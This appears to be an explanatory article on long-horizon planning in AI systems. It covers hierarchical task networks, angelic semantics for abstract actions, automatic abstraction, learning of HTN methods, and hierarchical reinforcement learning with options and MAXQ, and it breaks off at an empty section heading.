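# Planning over very long timescales in AI systems: what works when people supply the levels of abstraction, and what remains unsolved

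## Why planning far ahead needs levels of abstraction

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the search for a course of action that leads from the present situation to a desired one. A hierarchical planner first arranges a few large steps, such as "go to the airport", and then works out the smaller steps inside each. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, discussed this method with the physicist Sean Carroll in the 2020 podcast *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Russell said that if people give a program the hierarchy, by telling it which actions are the smallest and which larger actions they combine to form, known algorithms can construct very long plans, such as a plan for a month of work in a factory. But people have to provide the larger actions, he said,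 so "we are doing a lot of the work". He called the question of how a system could invent them for itself "one of the big missing pieces in AI".

One reason to plan with larger actions is that there are so many small ones. In *Life* (2013), a talk to a conference on automated planning, Russell estimated that a human life contains about 20 trillion actions, based on 100 years, 640 muscles and ten commands a second to each muscle. He put a trip to a single scientific meeting at about 3 billion. In the conversation with Carroll, he compared such numbers with AlphaGo, the program that beat the human world champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo looks perhaps 50 moves ahead, but Russell said 50 motor commands would take a person only about a tenth of a second into the future.

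These figures are rough and do not quite agree. At the 2013 talk's rate of 6,400 commands a second, 50 commands last about 8 milliseconds. Russell's other examples fit the faster rate better. He estimated that a PhD of five or six years takes a trillion motor commands and, in getAbstract's undated interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, that a drive to work takes tens of millions. At either rate, a planner that looks only 50 muscle commands ahead cannot plan even one step across a room.

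### States, actions and plans

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. A primitive action is the smallest action a system can take, such as one game move or one motor command. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the system can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A goal is a partial description of the desired final state, and a plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one that fits the goal. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, uses definitions of this kind.

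A plan lists actions in advance. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the system might meet, which is more useful where outcomes are uncertain. In reinforcement learning a system learns a policy by trial and error from reward, a number that it receives after each action and that measures how well it is doing. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, sets out the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, as a list of five things:

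M = (S, A, R, T, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R gives the reward for going from one state to another by a given action, and T gives the probability of each next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its original value, so distant consequences have almost no influence on what the system learns to do.

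A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its primitive action is to output a single token.

An abstract action is a larger action that an agent carries out through many smaller ones. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* gives the example of a robot in a house whose basic actions are "turn left", "turn right" and "move forward". "Go to the kitchen" is an abstract action, and it can be one component of another, "make dinner". A refinement is a sequence of smaller actions that carries out an abstract one, and most abstract actions have several. In Russell's example, a traveller in the San Francisco Bay Area can leave from San Francisco's airport or from Oakland's. One refinement of "go to San Francisco airport" is to walk to the station and take the train. "Take the train" needs refining too,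 and so on down to individual muscle movements. The abstract actions and all their possible refinements make up a hierarchy.

Descriptions of the situation can also be coarse or fine. A state abstraction leaves out whatever does not matter for the decision. Knoblock gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. Its planner can ignore whether the doors are open, since the robot can open them as it goes. But if the goal is to have a particular door open, the planner has to consider that door, because the robot may need to plan a route to reach it. The right abstraction therefore depends on the goal, even within the same building.

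### What a second level saves

Suppose that a system has ten primitive actions to choose from at every step and that the goal lies 12 steps away. A flat planner, one that works only with primitive actions, faces 10^12 sequences, a trillion. Now suppose that somebody has supplied ten abstract actions, each of which takes four steps to carry out, and that three of them in the right order reach the goal. There are 10^3 abstract plans to look through. Once the planner has settled on one, it must find the four primitive actions inside each of its three parts, at 10^4 sequences a part:

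10^3 + 3 × 10^4 = 31,000

That is about 32 million times fewer than a trillion. The planner can also start acting before it finishes planning. Russell remarked that a plan needs detail for the near future and can stay abstract for the long term. If the planner refines only the first of the plan's three parts before acting, it examines 11,000 sequences before its first move.

The saving grows with the length of the plan, provided that the number of levels grows too. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, give a general model. Let b be the number of choices at each step, k the number of smaller actions in each refinement, and n the number of levels, so that the finished plan has ℓ = k^n steps. A flat search costs on the order of b^ℓ. In the hierarchy every single refinement costs about b^k. The top level needs one refinement, the next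 level k of them, the one below that k², and the total is

b^k × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)) = b^k × (ℓ − 1)/(k − 1)

Since b and k stay fixed, the amount of search grows in proportion to ℓ. With ten choices per step, four actions per refinement and ten levels, the plan is 1,048,576 steps long and the search covers about 3.5 billion sequences, a modest amount of work for a computer. The number of sequences in a flat search for a plan of that length has more than a million digits.

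Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed analytically that, under stated assumptions, a hierarchy can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, also credit Richard Korf's 1987 work for this result. They extend it to several agents that solve parts of a problem at the same time, which reduces search time to logarithmic. By the same arithmetic, a plan of 20 trillion actions would need about 22 levels if each level grouped the steps below it in fours. Russell guessed in an interview with getAbstract that people operate at "dozens of levels", from small movements of the steering wheel to bringing up children.

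### The assumption that carries the saving

Adding the searches for the three parts, as above, is valid only if the planner can refine each part without upsetting the others. Russell gives an example from speech where this holds: once a speaker has decided to say "tongue", the movements that produce the "t" do not depend on anything else. But if the first part of the 12-step plan uses up battery charge that the third part needs, the planner has to search those two parts together, which means 10^8 sequences of eight steps. If all three parts interfere with one another, the number is 10^12 again, and the work on the abstract plan was wasted. In the general model of Bacchus and Yang, r interacting parts require a search of size b^(rk), which approaches the figure for planning without abstraction as the interacting parts take up more of the plan. The parts must also be of manageable size, because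 an abstract plan saves almost nothing if one of its steps contains nearly all the difficulty.

An abstract plan can also have no refinement at all. A plan to fly from Oakland may be sound at the level of airports, but it can't be refined on a day when Oakland has no flights. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, gave that name to a property of some hierarchies: whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one without going back to choose a different abstract plan. In a later analysis, they call this a strong requirement that hierarchies often fail to meet in practice. With the planners ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK, they found that abstraction made search more efficient only in hierarchies where the planner could refine most abstract plans. In other hierarchies, search was sometimes slower than without abstraction.

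Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, modelled how the benefit of abstraction depends on the chance that a given abstract plan can be refined. In their model, abstraction speeds up search considerably when that chance is either very high or very low, but may bring no benefit in between. A plausible reading is that unrefinable plans waste little search if they fail at once, and much more if they survive several levels of refinement first. The model is idealised, with the same branching and the same odds everywhere, so it doesn't predict exactly where the benefit would disappear in a real task. It does show that the choice of levels matters a great deal, and that having levels of abstraction doesn't guarantee faster search.

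### Simon's watchmakers and the faulty safe

The idea is much older than these analyses. Russell credited it to Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and early AI researcher. Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex things in nature and society tend to consist of parts within parts, and that this helps explain how they could come about at all.

His best-known illustration concerns two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of about 1,000 pieces each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he must start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding a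 piece, Tempus takes on average about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

Simon then applied the argument to problem solving. In his example, a safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100^10 combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one, at about 50 attempts each, and open the safe in about 500. As in the 12-step plan, the attempts for each part are added instead of multiplied. This works because the burglar learns from the click that a dial is right, so each correct dial can serve as a subgoal, an intermediate state on the way to the final one. It also requires that turning the next dial does not disturb those already set.

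Simon argued that real tasks should resemble the faulty safe because many systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the connections inside each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not absent. He described a building with well-insulated rooms, each split by thin partitions into cubicles. After a few hours the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ from one another for days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently. Over longer periods one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building. Those room readings are a state abstraction in the sense defined above, and a good one because the rooms are well insulated. Simon expected people's work to show the same pattern, and he noted that executives are generally believed to plan further ahead the higher they stand in an organisation.

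He qualified this claim by noting that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable systems, even if they seem common in nature. He also left it partly open whether the world really is hierarchical or whether people simply fail to notice and understand the parts that are not. For a planner, this means that the saving depends on the task as much as on the search method, because the task has to divide into nearly independent parts and a person or a program has to find them.

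### Who supplies the levels

Programs that seem entirely self-taught can depend on levels of abstraction that people chose. AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself, with no specialist chess knowledge. But Konidaris points out that its designers gave it the board as an 8 × 8 array of squares, each empty or holding one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, and gave it the legal moves as its actions. A robot in front of a real chessboard receives only camera images and can only drive the motors in its joints. To learn chess in any feasible time, it would first have to construct something like AlphaZero's squares and moves for itself, whatever the lighting, the viewing angle or the shape of the pieces. Konidaris considers this ability a precondition for general intelligence and thinks the field has studied it too little. *The Value of Abstraction* (2019)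 argues that any agent with finite space, time and data, including a person, can benefit from abstract representations.

Supplying good levels of abstraction is hard even for specialists. Knoblock (1990), in *Learning Abstraction Hierarchies for Problem Solving*, calls finding good abstractions difficult "even for people", and four years later he described the usual practice, in which the designer of a planning problem builds them by hand, as "largely a black art". His program, ALPINE, automated part of the job. It took a problem's definition, worked out which conditions could interact, and within a few seconds produced a series of simpler versions of the problem by leaving conditions out. This cut the search substantially on his test problems. But people still had to write the definition, including every action and all its effects.

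A hierarchy thus involves several pieces of work that need not come from the same source. Someone may name "go to the airport" as an action, but a planner cannot use the name alone. As Russell stressed in 2013, planning with abstract actions requires a model of their outcomes, which here would include where the traveller will be afterwards, and perhaps how long the trip takes and where the car ends up. Someone or something must still supply the detailed steps, such as the walking and the train ride. For any system that is said to plan over long timescales, we can therefore ask who named the abstract actions, who described what they achieve, and who or what filled in the detail.

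## Factory and warehouse plans built from hand-written task hierarchies

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is the classic way to plan with hand-written abstract actions. A designer names the abstract actions and lists the ways to carry out each one. The planner then searches for a combination that suits the situation.

### How a task network works

An HTN planner starts with one or more tasks. Some are primitive actions, and the others are abstract actions that the planner has to break down. For each abstract action, the designer writes one or more methods. *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning*, Pat Langley's 2025 review of the field, defines a method as a task, its subtasks and the conditions under which the method applies. One method for "go to San Francisco airport" might have the subtasks "walk to the station" and "take the train", and apply if the trains are running.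 Another might have "drive to the airport" and "park", and apply if the traveller has a car.

In his 2013 talk, Russell wrote the airport example as a list that changes with each expansion. The planner begins with one abstract action that stands for everything the traveller is going to do:

[Act]

Two methods are available. One replaces Act with a trip to San Francisco's airport (SFO) followed by whatever comes next, and the other does the same with Oakland's (OAK):

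[GoSFO, Act] or [GoOAK, Act]

If the planner tries San Francisco, it next has to expand GoSFO. One method uses BART, the Bay Area's rail network:

[WalkToBART, BARTtoSFO, Act]

The Act at the end is the part of the plan still undecided. The planner picks an abstract action from the list, finds a method whose conditions hold at that point in the plan, and replaces the action with the method's subtasks. It repeats this until only primitive actions remain. If no method applies, it returns to an earlier choice and tries another. For example, a planner that chose Oakland and then found no flight would go back to [Act] and expand it into the San Francisco trip.

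An HTN planner still searches, but its methods exclude most of the sequences that a flat planner would consider. A flat planner might try walking to the station and straight back home, but the HTN planner never examines that sequence because no method contains it. However, if nobody has written a method for taking the bus, the HTN planner cannot plan to take the bus, even on a day when nothing else is running. At best, it achieves what Russell calls hierarchical optimality, meaning that it finds the best plan its methods allow.

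Designers can also require a step in a method simply because experts always take it, without specifying what the step achieves. That saves them from writing a full account of causes and effects, but the planner then cannot tell whether the step is necessary in a new situation.

### Bridge, sheet metal and Hitachi's factories

Dana Nau, one of the developers of the HTN planner SHOP2, sorts planners by how much knowledge of their field of use is built into them (Nau (2007), in *Current Trends in Automated Planning*). A domain-independent planner receives only a description of the problem. To be efficient, it relies on simplifying assumptions, for example that it has complete information about the state and that nothing changes unless it acts. Nau notes that exploring Mars and bending sheet metal satisfy none of the usual assumptions. HTN planners such as O-Plan, SIPE-2 and SHOP2 combine a general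 search program with methods written for one field. Other planners are built entirely for one field, and according to Nau, most planners in practical use are of this kind. His examples include the software that Amada supplies with its sheet-metal bending machines and Bridge Baron, which won the 1997 world championship of computer bridge.

Hand-written abstract actions often come from concepts that people in the field have already named. Bridge Baron, for example, has a task for what bridge players call a finesse, a way of winning a trick with a card that an opponent could beat if the cards lay differently. In the program's hierarchy, "Finesse" breaks down into tasks such as "LeadLow" and "StandardFinesse", which eventually break down into the play of single cards.

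O-Plan was developed at the University of Edinburgh, and the university's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI) used a variant of it to build a factory scheduler for Hitachi. AIAI's project summary, *TOSCA*, explains that Hitachi was receiving many requests for scheduling systems. Most commercial systems of the time used simple rules to decide which job to send out next, and they handled conflicting objectives poorly, such as meeting delivery dates while limiting unfinished work in the factory. TOSCA (The Open SCheduling Architecture) gradually narrows down which resource each operation may use and when it may start, and checks for constraints that are in danger of being broken.

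The scheduler works at two levels of detail. Its high-level schedule assigns each operation to one resource, such as a machine, and to a limited period. A factory can stop there and let its staff choose the exact starting times, or it can have TOSCA produce a detailed schedule that includes them. People defined the operations, the constraints and both levels, and the program worked out the allocation. The project took five person-years over two and a half years.

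Russell has said that a plan for a month of factory work contains some 600 million operations. This spoken claim remains unconfirmed, since AIAI gives no plan length for TOSCA and Russell may have had another factory in mind. Over 30 days of round-the-clock production, the figure comes to about 230 operations a second, so the plant must be very large or the operations very small.

If each action breaks down into ten smaller ones, nine levels of breakdown are enough to produce a plan of a billion steps. A factory that makes thousands of identical items can also use the same methods for each item. The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor guide to how hard the plan was to find.

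### When an abstract plan can be trusted

A planner can settle the abstract plan first and never reconsider it if the hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which Russell called the "Holy Grail" of HTN planning. Bacchus and Yang doubted that hierarchies have it in general, but they found conditions that guarantee it in hierarchies made by leaving out details. A program can check some of these conditions quickly from how people wrote the actions.

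Early planners instead repaired their plans as they expanded them. Earl Sacerdoti, who built several of these planners, described the technique in a survey of the field (Sacerdoti (1981), in *Automatic Problem Solving*). While expanding an abstract plan, the planner checks that the smaller actions produce the intended effects of the larger ones, and it patches the plan where they do not. The hierarchy keeps the number of effects to check low, but the planner detects a bad abstract plan only after it has begun to work out the details.

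Part of the difficulty was that nobody had specified what an abstract action does. Russell quoted the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 2000 that the semantics of hierarchical planning had "never been clarified". The effects of a primitive action such as "turn left" are easy to write down, but the effects of GoSFO (going to San Francisco airport) depend on how the traveller gets there. His car ends up at the airport if he drives and stays at home if he takes the train. A description that puts the car at the airport is therefore false whenever he takes the train. A description limited to what is true in both cases omits the car's location, so the planner cannot determine whether he could drive home after his trip.

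Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, proposed a solution. They describe an abstract action by its reachable set, which contains every state that the system could bring about by one refinement or another. For an abstract action h that begins in state s, this can be written as

REACH(s, h) = {s′ : some refinement of h leads from s to s′}

For two abstract actions in a row, the planner takes each state that the first can reach and collects all the states that the second can reach from there:

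REACH(s, [h₁, h₂]) = the union of REACH(s′, h₂) over all s′ in REACH(s, h₁)

The plan can succeed exactly when this final set contains a state that meets the goal. The reachable set of GoSFO includes a state with the car at the airport and another with the car at home. The traveller can choose to take the car, so a plan to drive home afterwards can work.

The name "angelic" refers to who chooses which state in the set comes about. Here the planner chooses, and it will pick a state that meets the goal if there is one, so one such state is enough. If an opponent chose instead, the planner could rely on the plan only if every state in the set met the goal.

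With this definition, Marthi and colleagues proved that the downward refinement property always holds if the descriptions of the abstract actions are true. A state belongs to a plan's reachable set only if some refinement of the plan leads to it, so a plan whose set contains a goal state must have a refinement that reaches the goal. Somebody still has to write true descriptions, which Russell presented as the next problem immediately after stating the theorem.

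Exact reachable sets can be too complicated to write down, so the method uses two approximations. An upper description covers every reachable state and may include some unreachable ones. A lower description includes only states that the system can certainly reach, and may leave some out:

lower set ⊆ REACH(s, h) ⊆ upper set

If the lower set of a plan contains a goal state, the plan works and the planner can commit to it. If the upper set contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan without refining it further. If neither condition holds, the planner refines the plan a little and tests it again.

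Once the planner has committed to an abstract plan, it picks a goal state that the plan can certainly reach and works backwards. It chooses a state from which the last abstract action can reach that goal state, then does the same for each earlier action until it gets to the start. Each abstract action becomes a small problem with a fixed beginning and end. The planner can solve these problems independently if the states record everything the problems share, such as battery charge.

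### A warehouse with 22 steps, and one with 90

Russell illustrated the method with a simulated warehouse in which a gripper moves blocks around a small grid. The gripper must stay inside the grid, cannot pass through blocks, and can turn around only in the top row. The smaller example has three blocks, A, B and C, and four places to put them, T1 to T4. The goal is to get C onto T4. The gripper cannot simply carry C across, and the full plan has 22 steps.

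The plan is easier to follow as three larger actions, each of which moves a block. The last one puts C in its place. In each move, the gripper travels to a block, picks it up, travels to a new position and puts the block down. The six journeys take 16 steps in total, and the three pickups and three put-downs take the other six.

Each journey is an instance of an abstract action called Navigate, which has both kinds of description. The upper description says that the gripper leaves its old square and arrives at the target, where it may face either way. The lower description guarantees the same outcome if the target square and the whole top row are free, and guarantees nothing otherwise. The gripper might still be able to get through with a block in the top row, but finding out would require a search, and the lower description can omit such cases without being false. Whenever its conditions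 hold, the planner can establish that a journey is possible before working out any of the steps.

The team wrote these descriptions in a notation called NCSTRIPS. It extends an older notation, STRIPS, which lists the facts an action makes true and the facts it makes false. NCSTRIPS also lists facts that the action may make true or false, depending on the refinement. For example, GoSFO makes "at SFO" true and may make "car at SFO" true.

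On a larger instance, a 5 × 8 grid with a 90-step solution, neither a flat search nor a hierarchical search without descriptions finished within 10,000 seconds (almost three hours). The hierarchical planner had larger actions to work with, but without descriptions it could not tell whether an abstract plan would work before going into the details. Naming the abstract actions was therefore not enough, at least on this task. One instance from a small artificial world does not establish how large the advantage of descriptions would be elsewhere.

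Jason Wolfe, one of the three authors, extended the method in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*. His algorithm uses descriptions that also bound the cost of an abstract plan, so the planner can look for a good plan and not just a workable one. It also applies a different state abstraction to each task, which keeps the planner from repeating the same calculation in situations that differ only in irrelevant ways. Wolfe reports that the algorithm can find hierarchically optimal plans exponentially faster than earlier algorithms. These plans are optimal only relative to the hierarchy, so a poor set of methods can yield a poor plan even when the search is perfect.

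Russell said in 2013 that most real tasks of this kind need richer descriptions than the ones his group had developed. Actions can have uncertain outcomes, the system may not know the whole state, and several things may happen at once. The guarantee also depends on people writing correct descriptions. If the lower description of GoSFO omits the fact that the trains stop at night, the planner may commit to a plan that leaves the traveller at a closed station.

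### Levels made by leaving things out

The search for automatic levels of abstraction began almost as early as planning research. According to Sacerdoti's survey, Newell, Shaw and Simon used abstraction in GPS, one of the first problem-solving programs. To find a proof in logic, GPS first solved a simpler version of the problem that ignored the connectives, such as "and" and "or", and the order of the symbols. It then used the solution as an outline for the full proof.

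Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, presented ABSTRIPS, a program that derives several levels from an ordinary STRIPS description by ranking the preconditions of actions. A precondition gets a low rank if a short plan can achieve it once all the higher-ranked ones hold. The planner considers only the highest-ranked preconditions at the top level, and each lower level adds some of the rest. For a robot that moves boxes between rooms, the top level includes the precondition that a doorway exists, because the robot cannot make one, and a lower level adds the precondition that the door is open.

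*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* sets out a different criterion, monotonicity, which is closely related to the one that Knoblock's program ALPINE uses. ALPINE looks for levels where adding detail doesn't change what the more abstract plan has already settled. For example, in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A natural hierarchy starts with only the largest disc and adds the next largest at each level. Moving the smaller discs never changes where the larger ones are, so later planning leaves the earlier plan intact. The algorithm in *A theory of abstraction* reformulated the puzzle without human help.

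Even if every later level leaves an abstract plan unchanged, the plan may have no detailed version. Bacchus and Yang showed that a planner using ALPINE's levels may still have to go back and choose another abstract plan. They proposed HighPoint, a procedure that adjusts the levels using estimates of how likely the planner is to succeed in refining its plans.

ABSTRIPS and ALPINE can leave out only details that people have already written as predicates, which are statements such as "the door is open" that are true or false in a given state. An abstract step in ABSTRIPS is one of the original actions with some of its preconditions removed, such as "go through the doorway" regardless of whether the door is open. Removing preconditions cannot by itself produce an action such as "prepare the room for a meeting", which groups many different steps under one purpose.

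### Learning the methods from examples

Programs that learn HTNs try to construct such groupings. According to Langley's review, they need predicates for describing states and goals, a model of what each primitive action does, and sample plans. A human trainer can provide the sample plans, or the program can find them by searching for solutions to easy problems. Some programs also need the trainer to mark how each sample plan divides into parts, which is much of the work of building the hierarchy.

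Suppose a learner receives records of two trips to the airport, one by train and one by car. It first has to work out which steps in each record belong together. For instance, the walk and the train ride form one part of the trip, and the security check belongs to a later part. Some systems do this by reasoning backwards from the goal to the steps that made it possible. Others look for sequences that recur across many plans, as one would infer a grammar from sentences.

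The learner then has to recognise that the train journey and the drive are two methods for the same task, which it can do by grouping methods that achieve the same goal. Finally, it has to work out when each method applies. The learner can't easily tell from one train journey on a Tuesday that it mattered whether trains were running but not what day it was. Langley considers this step the hardest part of the problem and its "weakest link". Some programs analyse why a single example worked, but the conditions they derive are often too specific. Programs that compare successes with failures reach more general conditions, but many of them need more examples. Langley found no experiment that compares the two kinds of program.

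After two decades of research, learning has not replaced writing HTNs by hand. Several of the seven challenges Langley names concern the help that learners still need. Most systems assume that the descriptions of the primitive actions are correct and that the sample plans are complete, and they need people to write the predicates. A learner can thus build "go to the airport" from smaller actions, but it relies entirely on predicates people wrote to describe where things are. It learns abstract actions but not the state abstractions that go with them.

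People often pick up a new skill from a few examples, but learning systems need more to find the right conditions for a method. Learned methods can also miss how steps depend on one another. In Langley's example, a method for building a tower may specify that block A goes on B and B goes on C, but not the order. If the builder puts A on B first, the builder can no longer pick up B by itself to place it on C.

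The two remaining challenges would matter most for planning over long periods. First, researchers have tested these learners mainly on moderately complex tasks that a system can master quickly, and not on long missions in which each new method builds on earlier ones. Second, checking a growing stock of methods may slow the planner down. Langley knows of no reported case of this in HTN learning but expects it in complex tasks. In 2013, Russell said that many researchers were looking for ways to learn such structures from a blank slate. He suggested building up partial knowledge over time instead, since even a weak theory can support a loose abstract plan.

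More recent work reduces human input. In *Automating Hierarchical Task Network Learning*, Li (2024) has a program learn simple methods before harder ones. The program starts from classical planning problems, in which people have already written the predicates and actions, although Li describes the learning as fully automatic.

Other researchers use language models to fill in missing methods, so that nobody has to write them by hand. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) calls the need for a complete and correct set of methods "a major stumbling block" to wider use of HTN planning. It follows earlier work on ChatHTN, a planner that asks ChatGPT to break a task down into primitive ones when its own methods fall short. Smith and MacLellan (2025), in *L.E.A.R.N*, have a language model propose entire solutions and, if necessary, new primitive actions, which their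 system checks before adding them to the network. Language models can do this because they have learned from a great deal of text in which people describe how they divide up their tasks.

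## Reinforcement learning inside a hierarchy that people wrote

The methods in a task network list every way of carrying out an abstract action. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, people write part of the structure and leave some choices open, and a program settles those choices by trial and error. For example, the designers only need to know where in the task a route must be chosen, not which route is fastest.

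Long tasks are hard for a flat learner, which has no abstract actions, because the reward arrives late. When it first completes a delivery, for example, it learns only that the last step before the reward was good. On later attempts it learns the same about the step before that, and so on back to the start. The time needed to learn therefore depends on the length of the path, as Thomas Dietterich explains in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), which introduced the MAXQ method. An abstract action shortens the path because information about a reward can pass back across all its steps at once.

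### Options and their value

The most widely used definition of an abstract action in reinforcement learning comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call it an option and define it by three things:

o = (I, π, β)

I is the set of states in which the option may start. π is the policy the system follows while the option runs. β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. For an option called "open the door", I contains the states in which a door is present, π is the policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β equals 1 once the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after a single step, so a learner can compare single actions and longer options on the same scale.

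To make that comparison, the learner needs a value for actions of varying length:

Q(s, o) = E[ r + γ^k × max Q(s′, o′) ]

Q(s, o) is the total discounted reward that the system can expect if it starts option o in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. E is the average over chance outcomes. The option runs for k steps and stops in state s′, and r is the total reward collected during those steps, discounted back to the moment the option began. The maximum is over all options o′ that can start in s′, and γ is the discount factor, raised to the power k because k steps have passed.

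Suppose γ is 0.9 and a walk to the next hallway takes six steps, brings no reward on the way and ends where the best continuation is worth 1. The walk is then worth 0.9^6, or about 0.53. If the system slips half the time and needs eight steps, the average drops to about 0.48. A learner does not have to know these odds. Each time an option ends, it corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

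Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α × [ r + γ^k × max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The system could move up, down, left or right, but a third of its moves went in a wrong direction. They wrote two options by hand for each room, one for walking to each exit, for a total of eight.

They began with planning, for which they also supplied an accurate model of where each option leads. In each round, the program recalculated the value of every cell from the values of the cells that a single move or option could reach. When the goal was in a hallway and only the four moves were available, correct values spread outwards by one cell per round. With the hallway options, they covered the adjoining rooms after one round and the whole grid after two. In the learning experiments, which required no model, the system reached the goal much sooner with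 the options, even on its first attempt.

Hallway options work very well when the goal is in a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the eight options alone could never plan a route to it, because each of them ends in a hallway. A learner restricted to them reached the goal only by chance while moving between hallways, and in the long run it did worse than the other learners. Adding the four single moves back solved the problem and kept much of the speed in planning. But extra options can also slow planning down, as in a result by Hauskrecht and others that Sutton and colleagues cite.

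At each step, the system can compare the value of continuing its current option with the value of switching to another, and switch when that is better. Sutton and colleagues proved that this does at least as well as always finishing each option.

### A taxi with 500 states

The options in the four rooms came with complete policies. In MAXQ, the programmer specifies only the goal of each subtask, and the program learns how to achieve it. Dietterich explains the method with a taxi in a five-by-five grid. The passenger's starting point and destination are each one of four squares, marked red, green, blue and yellow. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger or put the passenger down. The program loses 1 point for every action and 10 for a pickup or putdown in the wrong situation, and it gains 20 for a successful delivery.

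The taxi can be in 25 squares, the passenger can be in five places (the four marked squares or the taxi), and there are four destinations. That gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The programmer divides the task as follows:

- Root (the whole task) uses Get and Put.
- Get uses Navigate, with the passenger's location as the target, and Pickup.
- Put uses Navigate, with the destination as the target, and Putdown.
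- Navigate uses North, South, East and West.

The programmer also writes a condition for when each subtask ends. If a subtask can end in several ways, the programmer rates those endings with an extra reward that counts only inside that subtask.

MAXQ then splits the value of every choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the subtask under way, s is the state, and a is the action or smaller subtask that comes next. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs. C(i, s, a) is the expected reward after a ends and before i is complete.

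Suppose the taxi is one square south of the red square, where the passenger is waiting, and the destination is the blue square, seven moves away from red. The whole trip takes one move, a pickup, seven moves and a putdown. It costs 10 points and earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ stores this as four numbers. The move north costs 1. After it, nothing remains of Navigate, which adds 0. Completing Get takes the pickup, at a cost of 1. Completing Root takes eight more actions and brings in the 20 points, which adds 12:

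−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

The split is useful because each number depends on only part of the state. The way to the red square doesn't depend on whether the passenger is in the taxi or where the passenger wants to go, so Navigate can leave the passenger out of its state. It needs one value for each combination of 25 squares, four targets and four moves, which makes 400 values instead of 8,000. The system also has to learn navigation only once, since Get and Put both use it.

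At higher levels of the hierarchy, the program can ignore the taxi's position. The taxi is at the passenger's location when Get ends, wherever it started, so the program needs only 16 values for what follows, one for each pairing of pickup point and destination. This works only without discounting, because with a discount factor below 1, the length of the drive to the passenger would affect the value of everything after it.

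With all such omissions, MAXQ stores 632 values for the taxi problem. A flat learner stores 3,000, one for each of six actions in 500 states. Without the omissions, MAXQ would need 14,000, so the hierarchy by itself increases the number of values to learn.

### How much faster it learns

Dietterich measured learning speed on a harder version of the problem, in which one move in five sent the taxi off to the side. Once the taxi had picked up the passenger and driven one square, the passenger also changed destination with 30% probability. MAXQ with state abstraction reached the best performance that its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps. The flat learner needed roughly twice as many to reach the same performance. MAXQ without state abstraction started better than the flat learner, because it never tried actions such as putting down a passenger it had not picked up, but it took longer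 to converge.

The flat learner then kept improving and overtook MAXQ, because a MAXQ taxi that has begun to navigate to the blue square drives all the way there, even if the passenger has changed the destination to green. Dietterich removed this handicap by gradually letting the program choose again at every level after each step, much like interrupting options. The taxi's performance dipped temporarily while it learned about situations it had not met before, then reached the best possible level.

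A factor of two is modest, and the taxi world is tiny. In a maze of 100 squares, MAXQ with state abstraction converged about three times as fast as the flat learner, and in a much larger maze of corridors about ten times as fast. In the larger maze, there was almost nothing that a subtask could ignore, and MAXQ stored 52,043 values while the flat learner stored fewer than 16,704. State abstraction therefore cannot explain the speedup there, which most likely came from the restrictions on what the system could try. Dietterich chose the settings separately for each learner, so the ratios are rough.

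It can be hard to specify what a subtask may ignore. If the taxi has a fuel tank and loses 20 points when it runs out of fuel, Navigate can no longer ignore fuel, because the same move north now sometimes brings a large penalty that can't be predicted from the taxi's position. This kind of interference between parts also undermines hierarchical planning. Dietterich has the programmer divide the reward by hand, so that Navigate accounts for the penalty for driving and Root accounts for the penalty for running out of fuel. Root can then choose when to refuel.

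### Programs with gaps in them

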